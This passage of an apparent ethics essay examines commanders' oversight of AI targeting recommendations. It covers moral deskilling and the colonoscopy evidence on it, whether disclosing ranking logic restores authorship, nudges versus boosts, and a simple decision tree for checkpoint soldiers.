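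The reported Lavender reviews clearly fail this standard, if only because 20 seconds leaves no time to consider who else is in the house. Under the same standard, it would be wrong to blame only the reviewers, because they didn't control the conditions. Its list doesn't cover targets that never reached the screen, though one could argue that nobody is well informed about a recommendation without knowing the alternatives.

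Meeting the standard shows only that a commander could have been the author of the decision. A commander with good footage, no distractions and plenty of time can still rush through the nominations and approve them all. The standard therefore also needs a test of how the commander actually behaved. It is also vague about how much time is required, since "in a position to" could mean two minutes per nomination or two hours.

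The sensitivity test could help fill in that number. Suppose an army plants invalid nominations in an exercise and varies how long officers have to review each nomination. With five minutes, they approve valid targets 80 percentage points more often than invalid ones. With two minutes the difference is 70 points, and with 20 seconds it is 10. The army would then have good evidence that its officers can judge such targets in two minutes but mostly can't in 20 seconds. If it still scheduled 20-second reviews in the next war, it would know beforehand that its officers would mostly be ratifying the list.

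## Loss of moral skill through routine approval

Moral deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of the ability to make moral decisions well. Technology can cause it or its opposite, moral upskilling. Officers who learned to judge targets before the software arrived could lose skill even if they have enough time to review every target. After two years of reviewing mostly sound nominations, they may no longer notice the things that used to make them hesitate, and so judge targets worse than before.

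### Vallor's argument

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, warned that automation could deskill armed forces in this way. The argument has four steps:

1. Using force well takes practical wisdom, which people develop only by making such decisions repeatedly and learning from the results.
2. Machines are taking over the decisions that gave soldiers and officers this practice.
3. Supervising a machine exercises a much narrower set of skills.
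4. So unless officers get practice elsewhere, their ability to make these decisions will decline.

One of Vallor's examples is a West Point algorithm that ranked members of a terrorist network as targets and tended to put mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. Vallor imagines officers relying on such rankings, and eventually on software that also advises whether to kill or capture a target. The officers might then only have to make sure the instructions reached the right people intact.

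Vallor also asks how anyone would become qualified to overrule the machine. Expert supervisors have normally made many decisions of the kind they oversee, made mistakes, and been corrected by more skilled people. A commander who chose targets for ten years before the software arrived has that experience, but a lieutenant who joins afterward may never get it. The argument is therefore stronger for the next generation of commanders than for this one.

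The third step is open to challenge, because a commander who examines nominations carefully is also practicing moral judgment. But the commander practices only on the options shown on the screen and gets no practice in looking for missing ones, such as the radio mast.

Vallor concedes that decision trees and legalistic templates, like software, can take away practice in moral judgment. Sentencing rules can too. Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, gave an 11-month sentence to a man who had robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun after losing his job, and let him work during the day. When a higher court insisted on the two-year minimum, Forer imposed it and resigned. She still had her judgment, but a judge who had only ever applied the minimum would have had little chance to develop any.

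### What it takes to doubt a nomination

Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, and it guides people in acting well. In Vallor's example, honest people have learned whom to tell the truth, when, and how much of it to tell, and no rule could fully specify those judgments. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, contrast practical wisdom with technical skill, which follows fixed rules, and with philosophical wisdom, which concerns universal truths.

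Suppose the software labels an object in the orchard as a rocket launcher with a crew of four and gives it a score of 0.92. The commander remembers that the olive harvest has started. The four people have left their bags in the shade and are moving from tree to tree, whereas a launcher crew would probably stay close to the vehicle. Something about the nomination is wrong, but the software doesn't flag it.

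Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, describe ethical decision-making as a skill with several parts. People have to recognize what matters in a situation, weigh it, reach an overall judgment and act on it. In the orchard, the commander has to notice the bags, then weigh the risk of killing farm workers against the risk of leaving a launcher free to fire on the town. A commander who decides to wait for closer footage must then tell an impatient superior that the strike is off. When a system supplies a label and a ranking, it takes over some of the commander's noticing and weighing.

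Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, apply this to commanders who use decision-support software. They add that people form habits by deferring as well as by deliberating, so a commander who keeps accepting the software's quick answers comes to depend on them. They don't oppose the software, and they think a commander who routinely ignored useful tools would lack prudence. Their article argues for this view but doesn't test it. It describes Israel's use of AI in Gaza and expressly leaves open whether the officers involved lost any skill.

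### A year of sound decisions

A commander can lose skill even while reviewing every target carefully. Suppose a commander reviews 12 possible targets a day, 250 days a year. When human analysts supplied them, 30 percent were flawed, so the commander saw 900 flawed targets a year. New software now filters out most of these, and only 2 percent of its nominations are flawed. The commander therefore sees 60 a year, or about one every four working days.

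The commander still examines every nomination and has good reasons for every approval, so each one is a real decision. But the commander gets only a fifteenth of the earlier practice in finding faults. Suppose that the share of bad targets the commander catches gradually falls from 80 to 50 percent. No single approval would reveal the change, but the commander would become less likely to notice and refuse if there were children beside the launcher. Being able to do so is part of what made the approvals the commander's own. An expert given only 20 seconds per target, by contrast, may approve the whole list without really deciding, yet be as skilled as ever.

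On the same figures, deskilling is also not a decisive objection to the software. Before it arrived, the commander failed to catch a fifth of 900 bad targets, or 180 a year, and now fails to catch half of 60, or 30. Few people would accept 150 more wrongful strikes a year to keep officers in practice, even if Vallor is right that the loss of moral skill would be regrettable without any additional harm to civilians, much as people regret the loss of handicrafts.

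The loss matters most when the software fails. If the fighting moves to a city and 30 percent of the nominations are bad again, the commander will miss about 38 bad targets a month, compared with 15 before the commander's skill declined. Over a full year, the software would still prevent more mistakes than it caused, unless it failed for more than about four months. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research plan from the Australian National University, connects this problem to what Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation". The better a system works, the more its operators' skills decline, and the more those skills matter when it breaks down. People learn to handle strange cases partly by handling ordinary ones, which machines take over.

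### Evidence from colonoscopy

Vallor calls deskilling an empirical question, but neither Vallor nor Ringquist and Thompson report a direct test of it in an armed force. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues don't either. Their experiment with Australian cadets took a single session, so it couldn't show a loss over time. According to the Australian National University plan, the technology was too new to wait for a long-term study. The plan was to test whether people are more likely to cheat after a task in which a machine made the moral decisions. That would measure a short-lived effect on honesty, not changes in an officer's judgment over several years.

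The closest evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had introduced such a tool. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after, all performed by experienced doctors without AI. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 percent of 795 patients to 22.4 percent of 648.

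Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats before-and-after comparisons of this kind as a reason for further research, not as proof. Something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against blaming the tool alone. The centers' total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

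A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
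|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterward than at the start. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. The trial could have missed a modest loss, particularly because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Those doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

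Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss might therefore be real but temporary. That would only partly reassure an army, because a commander whose software fails during an operation is in the same position as the Polish doctors and does not have months to recover.

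A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years, and doctors who were already good at it learned faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years whether or not they use AI.

### Why a loss of perception need not be a moral loss

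The medical results apply most directly to noticing. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when a detection tool was on, which might explain a drop in unaided detection. A commander used to labels might similarly stop scanning the unlabeled parts of the image and miss the bags in the shade.

Weighing is a different ability, and commanders can practice it without choosing targets. A doctor learns to spot adenomas only by doing colonoscopies, but an officer also weighs other people's interests when deciding which platoon takes the dangerous road or how severely to punish a soldier. It is uncertain how much this practice carries over to decisions about civilians the officer never meets. The Australian National University plan also considers whether people could acquire moral judgment purely by thinking and studying. Its expected conclusion is that they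 cannot, because recognizing what matters morally probably takes experience.

In one respect, moral skill may be more at risk than diagnostic skill, because its decline could go unnoticed for much longer. A laboratory can confirm which growths were adenomas, so a clinic can track each doctor's detection rate, but judgments about acceptable harm have no such check.

Commanders can also lose moral skill without ceasing to care. Vallor, following Aristotle, treats moral skill as necessary for virtue but not sufficient, because a virtuous person also uses the skill reliably and for the right reasons. Commanders who know they have become worse at noticing details, and who still care about the people in the orchard, can ask someone else to look.

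### Freed time, simulators and bad habits

Automation can also give people better practice. Vallor notes that scholars talk less about deskilling than they once did, largely because computers freed many workers from filing and copying to do more demanding tasks. If an aid saves four minutes on each of 12 nominations, the commander gains 48 minutes. Spending an extra 16 minutes on each of the three hardest cases would give the commander more practice in moral judgment. But an army could also use that time to process more targets, which is a serious possibility given the reported pressure for more targets in Gaza.

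Simulators could replace some of the lost practice. Vallor doubts that they have the richness and moral gravity that real virtue requires. This standard seems too demanding, since many officers spend whole careers in peacetime, and armies have always had to prepare them with exercises. It is also better for officers to learn from simulated wrongful strikes than from real ones. After a simulated strike, they can find out who was in the building, which commanders in a war may never learn. Still, Vallor's doubt seems justified for the last part of the skill, acting on a judgment under pressure, because an officer who refuses a superior in an exercise risks much less than one who does so in a war.

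A more basic objection is that the older practice also taught bad habits. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues cite the Brereton Report, an official Australian inquiry that ended in 2020 and found credible evidence that 25 military personnel had been involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. By Aristotle's own reasoning, people who repeatedly act unjustly become unjust. But the inquiry also stressed that the great majority of Australia's special forces soldiers there had behaved honorably, so practice alone does not explain either group's conduct.

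Soldiers can also recognize that an act is wrong and do it anyway. In 2011 a British marine sergeant, Alexander Blackman, shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner and told his team that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the Journal of Military Ethics, questions whether deskilling is the right concept for autonomous weapons. The word assumes that people had the skill to begin with, and an army would have to check this before blaming software for its absence.

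### What a long-term study would have to measure

A useful study would test officers before they receive the aid, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell a lost skill from one the officers never had. It would test them again without the aid, first while they still use it in their daily work, as in Poland, and then after they have stopped, as in Norway. It would also need a comparison group of similar officers who never use the aid, since people change with experience, fatigue and new superiors. New lieutenants and veteran commanders should be in separate groups, because lieutenants may never acquire the skill, while veterans may lose it.

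Each part of the skill needs its own test. Researchers could plant details that the software doesn't flag, such as the harvesters' bags, and record who notices them. They could vary the number of families in a building to see whether officers' decisions change. They could also leave out a safer target to see who asks for alternatives. An exercise could include a superior who pushes for approval, to test whether officers act on their judgment. Where experts disagree about the right answer, researchers would have to assess the officers' reasons as well as their decisions.

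A study of officers would need a large sample. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase for each group of doctors to detect a change from 30 to 35 percent. If every officer judged 12 test cases per phase, a study would need at least 58 officers in each group to detect a change of that size, and probably more, because answers from the same officer tend to be similar.

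An army could collect some of this evidence during normal work. The Australian National University plan suggests that automated systems should prompt people for input on a random sample of decisions, to keep them in practice. If officers judged a random tenth of nominations before seeing any label or score, analysts could compare their answers from one year to the next.

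## Whether disclosing the ranking logic restores authorship

Officers who judge some nominations before seeing a score may find that they often disagree with the software, but they won't learn why. An obvious remedy is to tell commanders how the software builds its list. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. An influence makes a decision less the commander's own only if the commander can't take that influence into account.
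2. A commander who knows how the software built the list can take its influence into account.
3. So for this commander the influence is one more piece of information, and the decision is the commander's own again.

The second premise is doubtful. Whether it is true depends on what the army discloses and whether people can correct for an influence just by knowing about it.

### Four things an army could disclose

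At a minimum, an army could disclose that software put the list in order. The commander with the twelve nominations would then know that the order reflects somebody's view of what matters, and could start from the bottom, but wouldn't know which way to correct the order.

The army could also disclose the criteria and their weights, which in the running example are 0.5 for military value, 0.3 for urgency and 0.2 for expected civilian harm. A commander who would give civilian harm a weight of 0.4 would then know that the list ranks targets like the command post in the apartment block too high. But the weights are of little use without each target's scores on the three criteria.

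A third possibility is to explain a particular target's rank. For the command post, the screen could show 0.45 for military value, plus 0.18 for urgency, minus 0.14 for civilian harm, for a total of 0.49. The commander can then see that the danger to the families upstairs lowered the building's score by only 0.14. But this breakdown doesn't explain why the building was labeled a command post. The label may rest on a roof antenna, which is weak evidence if half the apartment blocks in the district have one.

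Finally, the army could disclose what the list leaves out. A commander could know every weight without learning that the radio mast exists. A complete account would also cover the 2,949 objects that never became candidates. Nobody could read all of those, but the army could summarize them by type and area, and note that no drone has flown over the south of the district for three days.

### Announcing a practice and revealing each instance

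Thaler and Sunstein object to governments using subliminal images, even if the government announces it. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, explains that such an announcement discloses the *type* of influence but doesn't let people notice each instance, or *token*, of it. If a government says it will fight obesity by splicing pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television program, viewers know the method but still can't notice any particular picture. Anyone in a cafeteria can see that the salad has been placed first.

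Bovens asks only that a watchful person could spot each instance of a technique such as the cafeteria display, recognize the intention behind it and raise the alarm. He doesn't require a sign beside the food explaining the arrangement, because he thinks such techniques "work best in the dark". A ranking meets this standard if the weights and values are on the screen, since a watchful commander could redo the sum. If a weight is secret, the commander can see the order but not the intention behind it. The missing mast fails the standard most clearly, because even a watchful commander can't spot an object that isn't on the screen. In this respect, leaving out a target is more like a subliminal image than a cafeteria display.

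Watchfulness also takes time that a commander may not have. In a 2020 thesis, Ivankovic develops watchfulness into a principle about the conditions institutions must provide. An army could, for instance, assign an analyst to look for slanted rankings.

Thaler and Sunstein propose a publicity principle as a safeguard: a government may use only nudges that it could and would defend in public. Hansen and Jespersen consider this too weak. An army might defend its ranking weights before a parliament while its commanders never hear of them. Under Hansen and Jespersen's stricter definition, a nudge is transparent if the people it affects can reasonably be expected to work out its purpose and method from the nudge itself. They combine this with a second distinction, between nudges that change behavior without reflection and nudges that work by influencing what people reflect on. The table gives one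 of their examples for each combination and adds one from a target list.

| | Works without reflection | Works through reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Road markings that drivers soon recognize as an illusion meant to slow them down; an "approve" box marked "checked by default" | A picture of a fly in a urinal, which makes men aim; a flashing note that children have just walked past the launcher |
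| Not transparent | Smaller plates in a cafeteria; a slightly larger picture for the top target | A doctor's choice of words for the risks of a treatment; "87 percent launcher" instead of "13 percent farm truck" |

In *The Transparency of Nudging*, Pajmon and Strle count nudges that exploit automatic processes and nudges that offer only type transparency among the most problematic for autonomy. The grid also suggests where disclosure will help. Commanders who learn that "87 percent launcher" leaves a 13 percent chance of something else can consider both figures. But if they learn that the top picture is larger, they may still look at it first, so it would be better to make all the pictures the same size.

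De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be resistible without being transparent. For example, a commander can resist the ranking's influence by opening every file, without knowing anything about the weights behind it.

### Whether announced nudges still work

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), tested how knowing about a default changes its effect. Their participants were highly educated and about 50 years old on average. They filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states what care someone wants if they become too ill to say so. It covered five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube. The boxes were already checked, in favor of comfort for some participants and prolonging life for others. Some learned about the defaults before they began and others after they finished. Everyone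 then filled in a second form with no boxes checked. The table shows how often they chose comfort over treatment.

| | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
| Second form, warned before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

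The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without removing it. Participants also learned from the warning that other people had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to take theirs as advice. The remaining effect counts against Levy's suggestion that defaults work as recommendations, at least as a full explanation. The results from the second form also suggest that an army may not be able to repair an approval by revealing the checked box afterward and asking the commander to decide again.

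The defaults made no difference on one question, which asked about the overall goal of care. With or without a warning, more than three-quarters of participants in every group chose comfort. Firm views may therefore protect people from a default's influence better than a warning does.

Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews later experiments and finds that nudges still worked after disclosure in all but a few. In one exception, by Gråd and colleagues, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 percent when the experimenters disclosed the default. The experiment closest to a target list is by Zhuo and colleagues, who showed products in order of their carbon footprint. Telling people about the order made no difference to what they chose. But Michaelsen lists this among several studies in which about half the participants or fewer could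 correctly answer a simple question about the disclosure. People may have overlooked the message, rather than understood it and been influenced anyway.

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 results from 23 publications with almost 16,000 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behavior slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, but that result is fragile. Two corrections for publication bias reduced the difference to about zero, although a third raised it to 0.40, and the difference disappeared in the studies that included a group without any nudge. Defaults account for 88 percent of the results, and only two of the studies took place in the field.

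A disclosure can also become a second nudge. Some of the messages asked participants to help the researchers, and Michaelsen cites an experiment in which the message had a larger effect than the default it disclosed. According to a summary from the University of Pennsylvania, disclosure had a beneficial effect in 38 percent of 87 tests and no effect in 60 percent. Only disclosures that explained how a nudge works made it significantly more effective. That helps when the nudge favors a good choice, as a pension default does, but it could make a commander more likely to accept the wrong target when a list ranks it first.

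Nearly all these choices were hypothetical or had low stakes. Officers deciding whether to kill someone might react more strongly to learning that a screen had influenced their decision.

### What it means if the influence persists

Suppose an army tells its officers that first place on the list raises a target's chance of approval by 6 percentage points. Disclosure will have helped if this effect then disappears, but the evidence so far mostly suggests that it would remain even though the officers know about it.

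Still, the 6 points could remain for different reasons. Some officers may not have taken in the message. Others may have understood it, decided the ranking was sound, and followed it on their own judgment. Only officers who understand the influence, reject it and give in to it anyway lose authorship. Such people probably exist, since Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, report that nudges can work on people who don't consent to them.

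Even if disclosure makes the effect disappear, officers may not be judging better. Bovens mentions people who add an expensive radio to a new car, though they would never pay that much for it the next day. When this is pointed out, they try to be consistent, but they may do so either by skipping the radio or by deciding that it is worth the money on any day. Officers could also overcorrect. Suppose they used to approve 60 of 100 top-ranked targets, of which 40 were valid, and after the disclosure they approve 50. They are judging better if 40 of those are valid, but if only 30 are, they have just become more suspicious of top-ranked targets.

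Disclosure can also help by letting people act before the influence starts. Bovens notes that a dieter can rearrange the fridge. A commander who knows that first place on a list matters can have the staff shuffle the list, or hide the scores until he or she has seen the footage. The first item may always attract the eye, but the commander will have decided how to read the list.

### Whether explanations make someone responsible

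Disclosure can also help a commander answer for a decision, whether or not it weakens the influence. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend explanations on this ground in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022). Their argument has four steps:

1. To close a responsibility gap, there often has to be a human who is directly responsible for the particular decision.
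2. People are directly responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters morally.
3. If the decision relies on a system's recommendation, this requires an explanation of the recommendation.
4. The most suitable explanation is often one that gives reasons, as a human adviser would.

In one example, a hiring manager named Herbert unknowingly discriminates by following biased software. Kozlovski compares him to a messenger who delivers the system's verdict. A commander who approves a strike on a "command post" without knowing that the label is based on a roof antenna is in a similar position.

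Schmidt and colleagues focus on cases where the human and the system disagree. Suppose the commander thinks an object is a farm truck and the software labels it a rocket launcher. If the software gives no reasons, the commander can't tell whether it has detected something that people miss. If the stated reason is "long tubes on the truck bed", and the commander recognizes the tubes as irrigation pipe, the disagreement is easy to settle.

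Explanations also remove excuses. In *That wasn't me!*, Schmidt points out that recruiters who still follow a recommendation after receiving an explanation understand the moral significance of what they are doing, so others can hold them accountable. This seems fair only if the recruiters had time to read the explanation.

Kozlovski also quotes the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who holds that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. A commander who watches a launcher fire on a town can justify striking the launcher without knowing why it ranked fourth. Another commander may understand exactly why the apartment block ranks so high, but have no authority to change the weights and nobody to ask about alternatives. The argument for explanations is therefore strongest when the commander has little besides the recommendation to go on.

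### When transparency misleads

Transparency might even make commanders less critical. The philosopher Hao Wang (not the Wang who wrote on hard choices) makes a similar argument about the FICO credit score, which more than 90 percent of US lenders use. As Klenk (2023) reconstructs the argument in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, people learn from published information that paying bills on time raises their score, gradually come to see the scoring rules as natural and objective, and stop asking whether the system is fair. This benefits the lenders, and Wang considers it manipulation.

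Published weights could have a similar effect in an army. A lieutenant who sees "civilian harm: 0.2" every day for a year may assume it is settled doctrine, even if an engineer entered the number during a test. A better disclosure would include who chose the weight and how a different weight would change the list.

Klenk doubts that Wang has identified manipulation, because treating all sorts of norms as objective is an ordinary part of social life, not a special weakness. If the scoring is unfair, the fault lies in the system, and there is no evidence that people would be better off if lenders kept the scoring secret. This seems right, since a lieutenant who has never seen the weight can't question it. But Wang's concern is a good reason not to present a weight as a bare fact.

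Klenk agrees with Wang that transparency can be manipulative, but bases this on the indifference view, under which manipulation depends on why someone chose a method of influence. An organization might explain its algorithm in a video because videos help people learn, or because a video will make the organization popular. On this view, only the second choice is manipulative, even if the videos are identical. Similarly, a contractor would be manipulating officers if it put a chart of reasons beside each target because officers who see charts approve more strikes.

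Whether the chart informs the officers matters more for authorship than why the contractor chose it. Extra detail may only reassure people, as it may have done in *Black Box Warfare*. An army could test this by putting false reasons in the chart during an exercise. If officers are just as willing to approve when the chart cites "launch tubes" on a vehicle that plainly has none, they aren't using the reasons to judge the target.

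### How much time each disclosure takes

Suppose a commander has 20 minutes to review twelve nominations ranked by software. If the commander learned in training that software does the ranking, disclosing this takes none of that time. The ranking weights are also best explained before the operation, when the commander still has time to object, because a commander who first sees them with a strike pending can do little about them.

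Reasons have to come with each target. Reading them takes 30 seconds per target, or 6 minutes for all twelve. That leaves 14 minutes for footage, enough for three files at four minutes each. The commander could save time by reading the reasons only for targets he or she is inclined to approve.

Looking through the 39 omitted candidates would take 39 minutes at one minute each. The software could more quickly search for substitutes whenever a nomination carries a high risk to civilians. For the command post, it might then show the mast, which the commander could consider in a minute or two. This works only if the data show that the mast relays the crews' orders, but no other disclosure would reveal a safer target, so this disclosure may be the most valuable one for the families upstairs.

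A commander with 20 seconds per target has four minutes for all twelve, which is too little time even to read the reasons for the ranking. Adding explanations to that screen would mostly create a record that the commander had the information, making it easier to blame the commander for strikes that nobody had time to judge.

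## Training and tools that strengthen the commander's own judgment

Explaining a ranking helps only if the commander knows how to use the explanation. A commander may learn that the software detects 90 percent of military targets and still not know how often its flags are right. Some psychologists therefore want to improve people's skills as well as the displays they use.

### How a boost differs from a nudge

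Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define a boost as an intervention that targets people's competences rather than their immediate behavior. Leaving every "approve" box unchecked by default is a nudge toward restraint. Teaching commanders to work out how many flagged objects are probably real targets is a boost, because they can use the skill on any list.

| | Nudge | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What people do | What people are able to do |
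| Mechanism | Changes the situation and relies on tendencies such as inertia | Builds skills, knowledge or decision tools, sometimes by presenting information differently |
| Persistence | Behavior usually goes back to what it was once the nudge is gone | The effect should outlast the training |
| Reversibility | People must be able to choose otherwise with little effort | People can leave the skill unused |
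| Cooperation | Can work without anyone noticing | Works only if people take part |

An army can test whether a measure is a nudge or a boost by removing it. The measure was probably a nudge if officers return to their old pattern of approvals, and more likely a boost if they keep judging better. A nudge that people meet every day can also leave a lasting habit, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that it has then become a boost.

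### Eighteen real targets among 67 flags

Suppose software with the low threshold from the first example scans 1,000 structures, of which 20 are real military targets. It again detects 90 percent of the real targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It is tempting to conclude that a flagged structure is very probably a target. To get the right answer from the percentages, the commander needs Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

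probability that a flagged structure is real = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

The calculation is easier with counts. The software flags 18 of the 20 real targets and 49 of the other 980 structures, so 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27 percent, are correct.

The percentages are misleading because 90 and 5 look directly comparable, but the 5 percent applies to a group 49 times as large. The counts already include the sizes of the two groups, so the commander only has to add and divide. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. According to Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, they have improved this kind of reasoning in experiments with students, patients, doctors and lawyers.

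A screen that shows "18 of 67" is a short-term boost because it helps only with that list. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught people to turn percentages into counts themselves. The training took less than two hours, and the trainees did just as well about three months later. A commander with this skill can redo the calculation when the army moves to a new district. If 100 of 1,000 structures there are real targets, the same software would flag 90 of them and 45 other structures, so about 67 percent of its flags would be right.

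The method needs an estimate of how many real targets there are, which in a war may be little more than a guess. It also can't identify the 18 real targets among the 67, or show whether striking any of them would be worth the harm to civilians.

### How good the evidence is

In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2025) review many promising laboratory results, but very few long-term studies and few tests of boosts in everyday settings. In one of the longer studies, patients with chronic pain received an interactive simulation of the risks of opioids. Nine months later, they were more likely to have reduced or stopped their opioid use than patients who had read a table of the same kind of facts. Herzog and Hertwig warn that professionals who learn a decision tool in a course may not use it at work. Most of their examples come from health, finance, schools and the internet, so an army would need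 its own tests.

### Why boosts are said to respect agency

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue that a boost needs people's cooperation, so its purpose must be visible to them, and taking part involves their own judgment. This answers much of the worry, raised about nudges, that an intervention can bypass people's reasoning.

Cooperation means less in an army, where a general can order every lieutenant to take the course. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that a boost in a compulsory school curriculum would limit students' autonomy, and the same seems true of compulsory military training. But a commander who decides about other people's lives has a weaker claim to refuse training than a shopper does. Answerability is a better argument for boosting commanders, because a commander who can work out the 27 percent can explain to an investigator why a flag alone was not enough to justify a strike.

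Critics doubt that the distinction between nudges and boosts matters much morally. Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge versus Boost*, argue that only a circular definition of a boost could make a policy permissible just by counting as one. Grüne-Yanoff (2018), in *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective*, however, holds that boosts and nudges face different moral requirements because they change behavior in different ways.

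Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, develops this point with the example of "self-nudging", which supporters of boosts count as a boost. They recommend that parents make family meals longer so that children eat more fruit and vegetables. The parent gains a skill, but the children are nudged. Likewise, a commander who has the staff hide the scores until the footage has played is nudging himself, but if he then orders the same screen for his deputies, he is nudging them. Bovens concludes that labels don't settle whether a policy is acceptable, and that we have to look at its details. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, agree that labels can oversimplify, but think labels help policymakers see the assumptions and values behind a measure.

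Better understanding can also conflict with better results. Bovens describes a chart showing that for every 200 women screened for breast cancer, one fewer dies of the disease and three undergo treatment they didn't need. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the chart, and Bovens suggests it may have feared discouraging women from screening. If so, a clearer chart could have led to more deaths. Hertwig and colleagues reply that the chart left out false alarms, and that nobody should make this trade-off on behalf of women who have different preferences.

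Their reply is weaker for targeting, because the trade-off isn't a matter of the commander's preferences. An officer who learns that 49 of 67 flags are wrong may start dismissing flags in general, leaving the 18 real launchers or command posts in operation. So the lesson should cover missed targets as well as false alarms.

Boosts also take time and effort. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say many take between a few minutes and a few hours, but people must be able and willing to learn. And someone still chooses which competence to build. An army could train its officers to read scores faster but not to ask which targets are missing. It could also use the training to shift blame. Herzog and Hertwig compare this danger to the fossil fuel lobby's promotion of personal carbon footprints, which drew attention away from regulating the industry. When a strike goes wrong, a general could similarly point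 to the course on natural frequencies and blame the officer, who had 20 seconds to decide.

### A three-question rule for checkpoints

Natural frequencies help when people know the rates. Soldiers at a checkpoint usually don't, because suicide attacks are so rare that nobody can estimate their probability reliably. Keller and Katsikopoulos, in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, designed a simple decision tree for soldiers who see a vehicle approaching. It has three questions:

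1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as nonhostile.
2. If the driver is alone, does the vehicle ignore signals to slow down, stop or move aside? If so, treat it as hostile.
3. If the lone driver complies, is there another sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat the vehicle as hostile, and otherwise as nonhostile.

The first question reflects the experts' view that insurgents value suicide attackers too highly to put several in one car. Keller and Katsikopoulos built the tree from military literature and interviews with German instructors and combat veterans. They applied it to 1,060 incident reports from Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009, published by WikiLeaks. Seven reports described successful suicide attacks. In the other 1,053 incidents, the people in the vehicles were not hostile, and soldiers killed or injured 204 civilians.

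NATO's guidelines listed five levels of force, from a shouted warning to destroying the vehicle, but gave almost no guidance on when to move up a level. The soldiers based that decision on whether the driver complied. They nearly always used more force when a driver ignored them, and stopped as soon as the driver obeyed.

| Nonhostile vehicles | Number | Labeled hostile under the tree | Civilians the soldiers killed or injured |
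|---|---|---|---|
| Several occupants | 890 | 0 | 183 |
| Lone driver, ignored signals | 74 | 74 | 10 |
| Lone driver, complied, no other sign | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| Lone driver, complied, other sign | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 1,053 | 78 | 204 |

Keller and Katsikopoulos estimate that the tree would have cut civilian casualties from 204 to 78, or by more than 60 percent. The 78 are lone civilian drivers whom the tree would have wrongly labeled hostile. Counting all of them as casualties is probably too pessimistic. But the estimate also assumes that soldiers would have hurt nobody in the other 975 vehicles, which is too optimistic because they would still have had to stop some of those vehicles. Soldiers used warning shots 799 times, with 33 civilian casualties. At that rate, one warning shot for each of the 975 vehicles would have hurt about 40 people, bringing the total to about 118, which is still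 far fewer than 204.

The table also shows that the tree does worse with lone drivers who ignored signals. Soldiers hurt 10 people in these incidents, while the tree would label all 74 drivers hostile. A soldier should therefore not treat the label as permission to shoot, and should keep looking for innocent explanations, such as the driver not having seen the signal.

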